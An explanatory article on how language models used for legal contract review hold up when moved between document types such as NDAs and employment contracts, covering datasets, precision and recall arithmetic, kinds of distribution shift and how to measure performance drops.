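# Robustness of language models to distribution shift in specialised domains such as legal contract review

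## What contract review asks of a language model, and what distribution shift means

Contract review means reading a contract to establish which rights and obligations it creates and what they would mean for the party about to sign. Language models, programs trained on very large bodies of text to interpret and produce language, can do parts of this work. A model's *robustness to distribution shift* is the degree to which it still answers correctly when the documents, the questions or the correct answers differ from those it was built or tested on. This matters in practice when a firm has a system that reviews one *document type* well and wants to use it on another. For example, the system may have worked on non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), in which one party promises to keep another's information secret, and the firm may now want to use it on employment contracts, or on master services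 agreements, which set general terms between a supplier and a customer. NDAs are then the *source type*, and the new kind of contract is the *target type*.

Moving a review system to a new type of contract is hard because correct answers are expensive. To test a system on employment contracts, for example, a qualified person has to read them and write down what the system should find. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) valued their annotations of the 510 contracts in *CUAD* at over $2 million, counting reviewers' time at $500 an hour. A firm that cannot pay for new annotations has a strong reason to reuse its existing system and the test results that came with it.

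### Four jobs on one clause

A system can be good at one part of contract review and poor at another. Take a clause from an imaginary NDA:

> Recipient shall not disclose Confidential Information to any person except its Representatives. This obligation continues for five years after termination of this Agreement.

The most basic task is *finding* a clause. A reviewer asks where the contract deals with duties that continue after it ends, and the system has to return only the second sentence. The training NDAs in *ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021) average about 78 sentences and list items, so most of the work is ruling text out. When the contract has no such clause, the reviewer's question is a *no-answer question*, and the system should return nothing.

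*Classifying* starts after someone has extracted the passage, so the model doesn't have to search a long document. It decides what the clause does, for example that it restricts disclosure but doesn't give a party the right to audit the other's books.

The system may also have to decide *whether the contract supports a statement* about its legal effect, contradicts it or does not mention it. The clause above supports the statement that some obligations survive termination, but does not mention reverse engineering. A statement that the recipient may share information with outside advisers is harder to classify because the answer depends on how the contract defines Representatives elsewhere. The contract supports the statement if the definition includes professional advisers, but contradicts it if the definition covers only employees, because the ban then applies to advisers. Koreeda and Manning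 discuss an almost identical case. They also describe the pattern in the clause's first sentence, a general rule followed by an exception that reverses it for some people. The rule and exception were in the same sentence or list item in 12% of the contract-statement pairs they examined, and the exception was in a different passage, sometimes pages away, in 7%.

The last task is *comparison with a playbook*, a client's written list of acceptable, negotiable and unacceptable terms. If the playbook lets confidentiality duties run for at most three years after termination, the five-year clause violates it. A model cannot determine this from the contract alone, because another client's playbook might allow seven years.

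Hendrycks and colleagues divide contract review into levels. The lowest is "contract analysis", which means searching hundreds of pages for the relevant clauses. The highest is "counseling", in which an experienced lawyer who knows the client's business weighs the risk and advises. Playbook comparison falls between the two. In a playbook, a senior lawyer has done the counselling once, in general terms, and written down the result for others to apply. The written version is easier to automate, but it holds only for the client, and often only for the document type, that the lawyer had in mind.

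### Three public datasets

CUAD, the Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset, tests whether a model can find specific kinds of clauses in a contract. It holds 510 contracts, with 13,101 labelled clauses in 41 categories such as governing law, audit rights and caps on liability. The contracts cover 25 document types, ranging from 34 maintenance agreements down to three non-compete agreements. All of them come from EDGAR, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's database of company filings. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such contracts are more complicated and more heavily negotiated than contracts in general. Law students with 70 to 100 hours of training labelled the clauses, and experienced lawyers checked the labels.

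Relevant text is scarce in CUAD, where the labels for one category cover about 0.25% of a contract on average. More than 99% of the training examples cut from the contracts contained no relevant text, and a model trained on them without reweighting typically learned to always return an empty answer. The researchers therefore gave the examples with no relevant text less weight.

CUAD divides its contracts into training and test sets at random, so a CUAD score measures performance on new contracts from the same 25 types, in roughly the same mix, and not on a new type of document. Even within the 25 types, the score can hide poor performance on rare ones. The whole collection has only three non-compete agreements, so the test set, which is a fifth of the contracts, probably contains one or none.

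ContractNLI tests whether a model can tell if a contract supports, contradicts or does not mention a given statement. Koreeda and Manning gathered 607 NDAs, 375 through web searches and 232 from EDGAR. They labelled each against the same 17 statements and marked the passages that justified each answer. A researcher in computational linguistics did much of the labelling with help from online workers, and paralegals reviewed the 17 statements. The official test set has 123 contracts, which gives 2,091 judgments. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) count 968 of these as supported, 220 as contradicted and 903 as not mentioned.

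Koreeda and Manning use "NDA" narrowly. They left out agreements between employers and employees, and confidentiality terms inside larger agreements, because these were "quite different from the rest of NDAs". Someone with a working NDA system would naturally want to use it on both. Not all of the 17 statements carry over, since one concerns whether the receiving party may share information with its employees, which hardly arises when the receiving party is an employee. Koreeda and Manning expect other contracts to show similar linguistic features, but they also expect practitioners to have to build a similar dataset for each further type.

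*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) tests classification, among many other things, through 162 short legal tasks, 38 of them made from CUAD. Each of the 38 gives the model a single clause and a yes/no question, such as whether the clause contains an audit right. Half the clauses come from the category in question, and the other half are a random sample from the remaining categories. Another 14 tasks come from ContractNLI, but they use excerpts instead of whole agreements and merge contradicted statements with unrelated ones. A "no" in those tasks can therefore mean that the contract forbids copying or that the excerpt concerns something else, and a lawyer would want to know which. The collection has no long documents because most models could take in only a few pages when the project began.

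The same audit clause appears in CUAD as a small part of a long contract, and in LegalBench in a task where half the examples are audit clauses. A model's results on the two can therefore differ widely even if it interprets audit rights equally well in both. CUAD also has no NDAs or employment contracts among its 25 contract types and no confidentiality category among its 41 clause categories, so its labels cannot be used to test what a model learned about confidentiality from ContractNLI.

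Playbooks and test material are often private. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) applied 95 guidelines from one company's internal playbook to five NDAs, which gave 475 decisions for the company's legal team to verify. This is a small sample of contracts from a single client, but it tests the work that contract reviewers actually do.

### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

*Accuracy* is the share of all decisions that a system gets right. It misleads when one answer dominates. In the data of Malik and colleagues, a system that answers "compliant" every time scores 86.5% and finds no violation at all. (Their text puts compliant decisions at roughly 70%, but the scores they list for each contract imply 411 of 475, leaving 64 violations.)

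Now imagine a system that flags 80 of the 475 decisions as violations and is right about 48 of them:

| | Contract violates the guideline | Contract complies |
|---|---|---|
| System flags it | 48 (true positives) | 32 (false positives) |
| System passes it | 16 (false negatives) | 379 (true negatives) |

Its accuracy is (48 + 379) / 475, or 89.9%, only about three points above the system that never flags anything. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are real violations, which here is 48 / 80, or 60%. *Recall* is the share of real violations that the system flags, which here is 48 / 64, or 75%. The system that never flags anything has a recall of zero. *F1* combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), which gives 66.7% here. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a system cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything.

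The same distortion appears in real results. When Malik and colleagues simply gave GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, the guideline and the contract and asked for a verdict, it averaged 75.8% accuracy, nearly eleven points below the useless system, with an F1 of 42.2% on violations. It caught violations but raised too many false alarms.

When a task has more than two possible answers, researchers compute F1 separately for each. Koreeda and Manning report that always guessing the most common answer to each statement yields 67.4% accuracy on ContractNLI, but an F1 of only 0.08 on contradicted statements. Separate scores also help trace where errors start. In an experiment limited to supported and contradicted statements, they gave a small model the correct passages so that it didn't have to find them, and its F1 on contradictions rose from 0.49 to 0.66. Much of the model's apparent misjudgment had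 come from failing to find the right passages.

Scoring how well a system finds clauses also requires a rule for what counts as a match, since a system rarely highlights exactly the words that a lawyer would. Hendrycks and colleagues count a match when at least half of the distinct words across the system's passage and the lawyer's appear in both. Their system gives each passage a confidence score, so a user can lower the threshold to catch more clauses but will also get more false alarms. CUAD results are therefore often reported as "precision at 80% recall". If precision is about 30% at that recall, the lawyer reads roughly two irrelevant passages for every relevant one.

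All of these measures depend on both the system and the set of documents it is tested on. Precision in particular falls when the target clause becomes rarer, even if the system treats every contract as it did before.

### How the distribution can change

Let *x* stand for what the system receives, a contract together with a question, and *y* for the correct answer. A *distribution* is a description of how often each possibility turns up. The joint distribution of inputs and answers factors into two parts:

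p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

Here p(x) describes which contracts and questions arrive and how often, and p(y | x) describes which answer is correct for a given contract and question. *Distribution shift* means that p(x, y) differs between the source and the target. In *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) likewise define a "domain" as a joint distribution, though they acknowledge that researchers have no settled meaning for the word. Their experiments use product reviews, encyclopaedia articles and similar texts, but the definition applies unchanged to contracts.

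*A change in the documents* alters p(x). For example, a firm might move its system from five-page NDAs to eighty-page master services agreements, where the confidentiality terms sit in section 14 and the definitions in a schedule at the back. The question of whether obligations survive termination still means the same thing, and the right answer still follows from the wording, but the system has to work it out from text of a length and layout it has not handled before. The technical literature calls this covariate shift.

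*A change in base rates* alters p(y), the share of documents in which a given clause or answer occurs. The literature calls this prior shift. It often accompanies a change in the documents, because p(y) is the sum of p(x) · p(y | x) over all inputs. Suppose that half of a firm's NDAs come from company acquisitions and half from suppliers, and that 80% of the acquisition NDAs but 10% of the supplier NDAs forbid the recipient to poach staff. The base rate of that clause is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45%. If acquisitions come to supply only one NDA in ten, the base rate drops to 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 10% = 17%, even though no one has redrafted or reinterpreted a clause.

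*A change of meaning*, known in the literature as concept shift, alters p(y | x), so the same words now call for a different correct answer. For example, the client's playbook caps confidentiality at three years in NDAs but allows up to seven in master services agreements, where the parties will work together for longer. The imaginary clause with its five-year duty therefore violates the playbook in an NDA, but the same wording is acceptable in a master services agreement.

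If only the documents or the base rates have changed, the labels on a firm's existing contracts are still correct, though the contracts may be unrepresentative. After a change of meaning, some of those labels are wrong, and a system that learned them well will give the same wrong answers with high confidence. Anyone can detect longer contracts or new vocabulary by inspecting the text, without knowing the right answers, but a change of meaning can leave the text exactly as it was.

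Where the line falls also depends on what *x* includes. If the system receives only the clause containing "Representatives", two identical inputs can have different correct answers because the contracts define the word differently, and this looks like a change of meaning. If the system receives the whole contract, the inputs are no longer identical, and the difference becomes a change in p(x). The same applies to playbooks. A system that has learned one client's NDA rules from past decisions will apply them to the next document type, whereas a system that receives the applicable playbook with each contract at least has the information it needs. Supplying the missing text makes the question possible to answer, but doesn't guarantee that the model will use the text correctly.

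### Which distribution is the starting point

Shift is a difference between two distributions, so any claim about it must specify which distribution the shift is measured from. This was rarely a problem for older systems, because a developer trained a classifier on a set of labelled examples and the "training distribution" was whatever those examples represented. A modern language model has gone through several stages, each with different documents, so the phrase can refer to any of four things.

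The *pretraining text* is the text from which a model first learned language. Developers usually do not publish it in full. The contracts in CUAD and ContractNLI all came from public filings or web searches, so web text used for pretraining may include the contracts a model is later tested on. Guha and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in one group of tasks, on legal citations, by using only court opinions from 2023, which they believed were not in the training data of most models of the time.

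*Fine-tuning data* are the examples used in a further round of training on a particular task, such as labelled clauses from CUAD. We can learn little about this stage from the pretraining text, because training on many contracts is clearly different from learning to review them. Hendrycks and colleagues gave a model, RoBERTa-base, about eight gigabytes of additional unlabelled contracts before fine-tuning it, and its score, a summary of precision across all levels of recall, rose from 42.6% to 45.2%. A tenfold increase in *labelled* contracts had raised the same model's score from 27.6% to 42.6%. RoBERTa-base is small and dates from 2019, so the proportions may not hold for current models.

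Many current systems are not fine-tuned on contracts. Instead, a lawyer or engineer writes instructions, tries them on some documents and revises them until the answers look right. Those *prompt-development documents* then serve partly as a training set, particularly if the prompt includes worked examples. Calderon and colleagues define shift relative to the labelled training data for a fine-tuned model, and relative to the source of the examples for a model that learns from examples in its prompt. Malik and colleagues also used development texts, although their system uses GPT-4.1 without further training. They tested each of the system's rules on a passage they had rewritten to break the corresponding guideline, and fixed the rules that failed to detect the violation.

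The *test set that justified deployment* is the set of documents on which the system performed well enough to be approved. It should be separate from the documents used to develop the prompt. Zhang and colleagues experiment on one group of contracts, then fix each model's settings before running it on separate test contracts. If a firm tunes a prompt on twenty NDAs and reports its score on the same twenty, the score is probably too high.

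Different claims about shift need different starting points:

| Claim | Starting point |
|---|---|
| A model has done well on a public test because it met the contracts before | Pretraining text |
| A fine-tuned model loses accuracy on a new document type, or regains it after further training | Fine-tuning data |
| A prompted model loses accuracy on a new document type, or answers differently after a change in the request | Prompt-development documents, including any examples in the prompt |
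| A target type differs from what the firm has approved, incoming contracts have drifted, or an old confidence threshold no longer holds | Test set that justified deployment |

A contract can be familiar by one of these standards and unfamiliar by another. An employment contract may resemble thousands of documents in the pretraining text while the firm's fine-tuning data, prompt-development documents and test set contain only NDAs. A vendor who says that the model "has seen plenty of employment contracts" may well be right, but the firm would still not have measured how well the system reviews them.

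## Listing what changes between two document types

Before a firm runs a model on any employment contract, it can list how employment contracts differ from the NDAs on which its system already works. It needs a handful of contracts of each type, the system's questions or playbook, and the rules that annotators followed when they wrote the test answers. It also needs two people, one who built or tested the system and a lawyer who handles employment contracts. They take the system's questions one at a time and compare the two document types on seven points:

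1. which clauses occur, and how often
2. headings and wording
3. length, and the position of the clause
4. cross-references and documents incorporated by reference
5. the party for whom the reviewer acts
6. words whose legal effect changes
7. the rule that decides what counts as an answer

Each entry in the list gives a difference, an error it could cause and a test that would show the error. Clause counts show changes in base rates. Differences in headings, wording, length and cross-references are changes in the documents. A new client, legal effect or annotation rule changes the meaning. Software can also measure the statistical distance between two sets of texts, but a lawyer can't tell from that number which question the model will answer incorrectly.

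For the NDA side, the clause from the imaginary NDA above will do: the recipient may disclose only to its Representatives, and the duty lasts five years after termination. Here is an equally imaginary employment clause:

> **11. Conduct.** The Employee shall not, during the employment or after it ends, disclose the Company's confidential information except in the proper performance of their duties. The Information Policy in the Staff Handbook, as amended from time to time, forms part of this contract.

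### Which clauses occur, and how often

The comparison begins with the system's questions, because some of them won't apply to the new document type. Koreeda and Manning wrote ContractNLI's 17 statements for NDAs between organisations. The statement that the receiving party must return or destroy information when the agreement ends also makes sense for an employment contract. The one about sharing information with the receiving party's employees doesn't apply. The statement that the receiving party must not reveal that the agreement exists needs a replacement, perhaps about whether employees may disclose their pay.

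The most awkward statements keep their wording, but more kinds of clause can make them true. One is that some obligations may survive termination. In an NDA, the surviving obligation will usually be confidentiality. In an employment contract, a ban on joining a competitor or a duty to hand back a laptop would also make the statement true. The system could therefore correctly answer "supported" even if the duty of confidentiality ended with the job. The firm should ask specifically whether the confidentiality duty survives.

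The target type also contains clauses that the system has no questions about. Haque and Singh (2024), in *Extracting Norms from Contracts Via ChatGPT*, point out that a manufacturing contract may have clauses that a lease lacks, and vice versa. The employment lawyer has to add the missing questions, since reading the old list won't reveal them.

The two people then count how many contracts of each type contain an answer to each question. They should check whether the way they picked the contracts skewed these counts. If they chose only employment contracts with a confidentiality clause, that clause has a base rate of 100% in their sample, and they can't use the sample to learn how the system behaves when the clause is missing.

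The counts matter because precision depends on them. Let π be the base rate, and let *specificity* be the share of items without the clause that the system correctly leaves alone. Then

precision = (recall × π) / (recall × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

Suppose that recall and specificity are both 90%. For 1,000 items, the results are:

| Items that contain the clause | Correct flags | False alarms | Missed clauses | Precision |
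|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (50%) | 450 | 50 | 50 | 90% |
| 300 (30%) | 270 | 70 | 30 | 79% |
| 50 (5%) | 45 | 95 | 5 | 32% |

The 50% row matches the CUAD tasks in LegalBench, which Guha and colleagues deliberately balanced. The 30% row matches CUAD's own test set, for which *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 4,128 contract-question pairs, about 30% of which have an answer. The 5% row might describe searching employment contracts for clauses on reverse engineering. In that setting, a system with 90% precision on a balanced test would raise about two false alarms for every real clause it found.

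Real systems can perform worse than this. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 scored 0.641 on F1 for the CUAD questions and 0.672 on F2, which gives recall more weight. If both scores pool all the questions, they imply a precision of about 60% and a recall of about 69%. With a base rate of 30%, the model must have returned a passage for about a fifth of the questions that had no answer. At the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would be 77% on a balanced test and 15% at a base rate of 5%.

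When a clause becomes more common, the opposite problem occurs, and a larger share of the system's "no such clause" reports are wrong. In the 5% row, 5 of 860 such reports are wrong (0.6%). In the 50% row, 50 of 500 are wrong (10%). If non-compete clauses are rare in the firm's NDAs but common in its employment contracts, a reviewer who has learned to trust "no such clause" will start to miss real ones.

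An average base rate doesn't help much with any single question. CUAD's 30% covers 41 categories, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that the random split left no test examples for one of them, price restrictions. The rate also depends on what the tester counts as an item. In *Customizing Contextualized Language Models for Legal Document Reviews*, a study of commercial leases, Shaghaghian, Feng and colleagues (2020) randomly selected ten passages from the lease that didn't answer each question. The share of relevant passages in their test therefore reflects that choice, and a system that reads a whole lease will process far more irrelevant text.

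*LLMs for Legal Subsumption in German Employment Contracts* (Wardas and Matthes, 2025) uses a dataset of 891 clauses, of which 112 (12.6%) were void, meaning they had no legal effect. At that rate, a model with 90% recall and 90% specificity in detecting void clauses would have a precision of 56%. Wardas and Matthes had removed duplicate clauses, so the rate in real contracts could differ.

### Headings, wording, length and position

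This arithmetic holds recall and specificity fixed, but the change in documents may alter both. The NDA clause refers to a "Recipient" and the employment clause to an "Employee". The employment clause is headed "Conduct", so a system that looks for a heading about confidentiality may miss it.

Legal drafters can also express the same rule in almost entirely different words. Shaghaghian and colleagues give the example of a broker who "is entitled to a commission from the vendor", which another drafter might write as the seller's duty to pay its agent a fee. For each question, the lawyer should collect the ways employment contracts phrase the answer, especially those that don't use the word "confidential".

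Rewriting the system's questions to suit the new document type may help less than expected. Koreeda and Manning trained one version of their model with each statement replaced by an arbitrary symbol. Its accuracy was 84.9%, against 87.5% for the version given the statements' actual words. A model fine-tuned on a fixed list of questions can evidently learn what to look for in NDAs while making little use of the questions' wording, so its answers may not change appropriately when a question is reworded. A prompted model relies much more on the wording, so the firm needs to know whether its system is fine-tuned or prompted.

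Length used to matter because older models could not process a whole contract at once. Liu and colleagues tested only models that could hold the longest contract in CUAD's test set, which runs to over 300,000 characters. A model can still confuse the relevant clause with similar text elsewhere in the contract. Most of an NDA is about confidentiality, but an employment contract may cover it in one paragraph and use the same words in unrelated clauses, such as "termination" in the notice clause and "return" in the clause about the company car. The two people should record where the relevant clause sits in each sample contract and which other passages use its vocabulary.

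### Text outside the clause

The employment clause has an exception for "the proper performance of their duties", and a job description in a schedule may say what those duties are. The clause also makes a handbook policy part of the contract. If the firm uploads only the signed contract, the system may report that the contract doesn't mention copying documents, which is correct for the file but may be wrong about what the employee must do. The policy applies "as amended from time to time", so last year's handbook may give a different answer from the current one.

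For every sample contract, the list should therefore record which outside documents it brings in and whether the system will receive them. It should also record references inside the contract. Koreeda and Manning examined statements where a general rule can have an exception in a distant passage. When the less common answer was correct, their model got 72% of cases right if there was no distant exception and none right if there was one. Only 6% of the cases with a distant exception had the less common answer, so the zero comes from very few cases, and the model was a version of BERT, which dates from 2018. The result is still a good reason to list distant exceptions.

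### The client and the legal effect of the words

Suppose the firm wrote its NDA playbook for a client that mostly receives other companies' secrets. The client wants short duties and wide exceptions, so the playbook caps confidentiality at three years. As an employer, the same client needs to protect its own secrets, so it may well prefer a longer duty. A system that applies the old playbook to an employment contract would flag a confidentiality duty longer than three years, even though it favours the client.

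Whether a clause is valid can also depend on which side the client is on. For *AGB-DE*, a collection of clauses from German consumer contracts, Braun and Matthes (2024) had legal experts mark clauses that were potentially void. They told the experts that the answer can depend on whether one party is a consumer or both are businesses, and asked them to take the position of a consumer living in Germany (instruction reprinted in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, 2025). The labels would therefore be a poor guide to whether the same wording is valid in a contract between two companies.

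In their employment data, Wardas and Matthes call a clause "unfair" if it puts one party at a significant disadvantage without being definitely void. An employer's lawyer wants void clauses flagged, since they can lead to expensive lawsuits, but may accept a clause that is only unfair to the employee. A firm that doesn't tell its system which party it represents may therefore get a review suited to the other party.

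Clauses restricting assignment, the transfer of a contractual right to someone else, can have different legal effects even when their wording is similar. LegalBench gives an example from a commercial contract, under which "neither party shall transfer, assign or cede any rights" without the other's consent. Under a German employment clause in Wardas and Matthes, "pledging of the remuneration to third parties is excluded", as is assigning it. The lawyers who worked on that dataset classed the employment clause as void, citing section 308 of the German Civil Code and a 1978 judgment of the Federal Court of Justice. A system trained on commercial contracts could find the employment clause correctly and then report a restriction that the employer cannot enforce.

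Their rule applies to a general ban in the employer's standard terms. The clause may not show whether it is a standard term, so the reviewer may need to learn that from outside the contract. The example is also specific to German law, so a firm in another country needs its own employment lawyer to write this part of the list. The firm should start with the words that determine its playbook answers. In the running pair, "termination" is an obvious candidate because it refers to ending an agreement in one document and a job in the other.

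### What counts as an answer

A model's score can fall because the annotators of the new documents followed different rules. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote more than 100 pages of rules for CUAD, and a firm that labels employment contracts with a two-page guide will mark some clauses differently.

Scoring rules can matter as much. Suppose an annotator marks a clause of 20 different words. One system returns only 12 of them, and another returns the whole paragraph, which has 60 different words including all 20. CUAD requires at least half of the combined words to appear in both passages, so the 12-word answer passes with 12/20 and the paragraph fails with 20/60. Liu and colleagues require the system to cover the whole marked clause, so the paragraph passes and the 12-word answer fails.

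Labels with similar names can also mean different things. "Potentially void" in Braun and Matthes means that a consumer could successfully challenge the clause, while "void" in Wardas and Matthes means that existing law and court rulings make it void.

Annotators also vary in how thoroughly they label. Haque and Singh checked some of CUAD's labels for termination clauses and found that the labels often left out relevant text. ContractNLI's main annotator read most of the test contracts in full, but for the training set checked only the passages that online workers had picked out. The cheapest safeguard is to have the people who label the employment contracts also label a few of the old NDAs. Since the system and the documents are the same, any change in the system's score on those NDAs comes from the new labelling rule.

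### The completed list

| Difference | NDA to employment contract | Error it could cause | Test that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses and base rates | Some questions lapse or widen; reverse engineering becomes rare | Many false alarms; "survives termination" is true because of another duty | Count answers per question in the target type, then recalculate precision |
| Headings and wording | "Recipient" becomes "Employee"; the clause sits under "Conduct" | The system misses the clause | Put employment headings and party names into NDAs with known answers |
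| Length and position | A whole agreement becomes one paragraph | The system answers from the notice clause | Submit the clause alone, then the full contract, and compare |
| Cross-references and outside documents | Job description and staff handbook | "Not mentioned" when the handbook has a rule | Submit the contract with and without the handbook |
| Party | The client now discloses secrets instead of receiving them | The system flags terms that help the client | Review one contract for each side and check that the flags change as the playbook requires |
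| Legal effect | In Germany, a ban on assigning pay can be void | The system reports an unenforceable restriction as binding | Have a lawyer pair similar clauses whose correct answers differ by type |
| Annotation rule | New annotators, guide or matching rule | The score changes although the system's answers do not | Label and score the same NDAs under both rules |

The list does not show whether any of these errors will occur or how large they will be. Koreeda and Manning expected their model to have trouble when the evidence for an answer was in several separate passages, but its overall score for finding evidence was slightly higher in those cases (0.94 against 0.91, where 1 is perfect). They also expected trouble when an answer depended on a definition elsewhere in the contract, and found none. That result is weak, because every such case had the more common answer, and a model that always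 guessed it would have done just as well. The model did perform clearly worse when an exception was far from the rule it qualified.

The list also leaves out differences that neither person noticed and any drafting that doesn't appear in their handful of contracts. It treats the differences one at a time, although they can interact. A system might find a clause under an unfamiliar heading in a short contract, or under a familiar heading in a long one, yet miss it when the contract is long and the heading is unfamiliar.

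## How far performance falls on a similar document

To measure how much worse its NDA system does on employment contracts, a firm has to test it on employment contracts with known answers and compare the score with a baseline. Two baselines are reasonable, and the choice between them can change the conclusion.

### Source drop and target drop

Suppose a firm builds a system using NDAs, and it scores 90 out of 100 on new NDAs but 78 on employment contracts. The *source drop* is the score on the source type (NDAs) minus the score on the target type (employment contracts), here 90 − 78 = 12. Much of what the system learned from NDAs seems not to apply to employment contracts.

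Suppose the firm builds a second version of the system for employment contracts, using the same underlying model and the same number of labelled examples, and it scores only 80 on them. The *target drop* is this version's score on the target type minus the score on the same type of the version built for the source type, here 80 − 78 = 2. Employment contracts are harder for both versions, and only 2 of the 12 points lost come from building the system on the wrong type.

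Calderon and colleagues set out how the two drops are related. Let SS be the score of the source system on the source type, ST its score on the target type, and TT the score of the target system on the target type. Then

source drop = SS − ST

target drop = TT − ST

source drop = target drop + (SS − TT)

The last term, 90 − 80 = 10 in the example, is how much the two types differ in difficulty when each has a system built for it.

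The firm needs both drops because they inform different decisions. Lawyers who check the system's work need the source drop because, if the scores are accuracies, they will find 22 errors in every 100 answers on employment contracts, compared with 10 on NDAs. Whoever decides whether to pay for new annotations needs the target drop, because the annotations would add only about two correct answers in every 100. If the purpose-built version had scored 89, the source drop would still be 12, but the target drop would be 11 and the annotations might well be worth the money.

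A system can also have a target drop when its score goes up. Suppose the firm tries the employment version on NDAs and it scores 85:

| System built for | Score on NDAs | Score on employment contracts |
|---|---|---|
| NDAs | 90 | 78 |
| Employment contracts | 85 | 80 |

The employment version scores five points higher on NDAs than on the contracts it was built for, so its source drop is −5. The NDA version scores 90 on the same NDAs, five points more than the employment version, so the target drop is 5. Calderon and colleagues call this the "unobserved" scenario, because a firm that looks only at the source drop has no reason to suspect a problem.

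The source and target drops are equal when averaged over both directions, because both averages subtract the same two cross-type scores from the same two home scores. Here, the source drops of 12 and −5 average 3.5, as do the target drops of 2 and 5. But the two drops can differ widely for a single move, which is what a firm usually has in mind.

The target drop takes more labelled data to measure than the source drop, because the firm needs enough labelled employment contracts to build a second system as well as a labelled test set. The size of the target drop depends on how many contracts the firm uses to build that system, since one built from ten contracts is a weak standard of comparison. The difference in difficulty can reflect lower base rates or sloppier labels as well as harder drafting. Calderon and colleagues reduced these problems in their experiments by using the same amount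 of training data for every subject area within a task and by balancing the answers.

### Transfers between types of contract

Few published studies appear to move a system directly from one type of contract to another. Wang, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Domain Contract Element Extraction with a Bi-directional Feedback Clause-Element Relation Network*, believed they were the first to do this for extracting details such as payment periods and deposit rates. They collected 340 Chinese contracts involving individuals and 1,422 commercial contracts, which annotators with a legal background labelled. The two groups differed in style and in how often clauses contained particular details. For example, 26% of the deposit clauses in the individual contracts gave a deposit rate, compared with 41% in the commercial ones.

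A simple model trained only on commercial contracts reached an F1 of 63.2% on commercial contracts. A comparable model trained on both commercial and individual contracts reached 65.3%. Adding commercial contracts to the training data also raised F1 on individual contracts, from 67.3% to 68.6%. So labelled contracts of one type helped a little with the other, even when the researchers already had thousands of labelled sentences of the target type. A more elaborate model that also learned which details tend to occur in which clauses reached 68.1% on commercial contracts.

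These figures show the difference in difficulty between the two types of contract, but not a source drop or a target drop, because every model had seen training examples of the type on which it was tested. Models trained on a single type scored 67.3% on individual contracts and 63.2% on commercial ones, a gap of 4.1 points. By the equation above, a model moved from individual to commercial contracts would have a source drop 4.1 points larger than its target drop. In the other direction, the source drop would be 4.1 points smaller. Some of the gap may be due to training data, since individual contracts provided about 13,600 training sentences with relevant details and commercial ones only 4,800.

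The test was also easier than switching to a new type of document would be in practice. Wang and colleagues removed details that occurred 20 times or fewer, and made sure that every kind of detail in the test set also occurred in the training set. A firm that starts reviewing employment contracts may find kinds of detail that the training set didn't include.

Xu, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *ConReader*, did test models on clauses they had not met in training. They trained several models on the 41 clause types in CUAD, then tested them on a separate dataset with 21 substantially different types. In one test, a model receives the name of a clause type and has to find matching clauses in the contract. The scores below, out of 100, summarise precision across all levels of recall:

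| Model | The 41 types used in training | 21 new types | Source drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConReader-base | 47.2 | 15.9 | 31.3 |
| Longformer-base | 45.8 | 3.8 | 42.0 |
| Hi-Transformer-base | 44.0 | 13.8 | 30.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | 43.2 | 14.8 | 28.4 |
| BERT-base | 31.2 | 4.7 | 26.5 |

ConReader, the researchers' own model, supplements RoBERTa with information from elsewhere in the contract, definitions of the contract's terms, and similar clauses from other contracts. In a variant of the test where the model receives an example clause instead of a name and must find similar ones, ConReader's score fell from 33.5 to 12.4.

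BERT has the smallest drop in score in the table, but only because it started with the lowest score. It lost 85% of its original score, while ConReader lost 66% and still had the best result on the new types. The size of a drop is therefore of little use without the remaining score. Longformer, a model designed for long documents, was second best on the familiar types and worst on the new ones, so a firm that chose a model by its score on familiar types could have made a bad mistake.

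Xu and colleagues changed the documents, the clause types and the annotation rules together, so their 31-point fall is not a good estimate for a system moving from NDAs to employment contracts. The annotators of the new dataset marked longer passages, including sentences only partly related to the clause, and the researchers loosened their matching rule to allow for this. Many questions about NDAs also apply to employment contracts, such as whether a duty of confidentiality survives termination. The result is more relevant to questions that the system has never had to answer, and to systems fine-tuned on a fixed list of clause types.

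This experiment also doesn't provide enough data to calculate a target drop. The second dataset had only development and test examples, so the researchers didn't train a model on the 21 new clause types. If such a model had scored 20, most of ConReader's fall would reflect harder material, whereas a score of 50 would mean the fall was mainly a failure of transfer. The target drop would also depend on the amount of training data. On CUAD's own clause types, ConReader gained 14 points when Xu and colleagues increased that amount from 10% to 30% of the full set.

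Private data suitable for a cleaner test may already exist. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), a paper on using language models to grade legal answers, describes a proprietary dataset with 60 training and 40 test examples for each of six document types, including NDAs, leases and master services agreements. Because each type has the same number of examples, a researcher could build one system per type, test each one on the other five types and calculate both drops for all 30 moves from one type to another.

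### Hard questions and changed documents

Many published results that look like evidence of distribution shift only compare easy questions with hard ones. In *ContractEval*, Liu and colleagues tested 19 models on the same 41 CUAD categories and 102 contracts. GPT-4.1 mini had the best overall F1, at 0.644. It scored about 0.9 on finding the governing law and the parties, but close to zero on uncapped liability, joint ownership of intellectual property and the notice period for stopping a renewal. Gemma 3 12B, a smaller open model, also scored close to zero on these three. The researchers concluded that models do worse on rare and long clauses.

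Those scores came from the same model and the same documents, and only the question changed. A firm can infer from them that a different mix of questions would affect the average, but not that GPT-4.1 mini would lose accuracy on employment contracts.

Suppose a system finds 90% of the relevant clauses for easy questions and 30% for hard ones. If eight of a firm's ten NDA questions are easy, average recall is 78%. If only four of its ten employment questions are easy, the average is 54%. Recall drops 24 points because more of the questions are hard, even though the system is no worse at either kind. The firm can test whether the documents themselves cause trouble by comparing scores on questions that apply to both types of contract and reporting the new questions separately.

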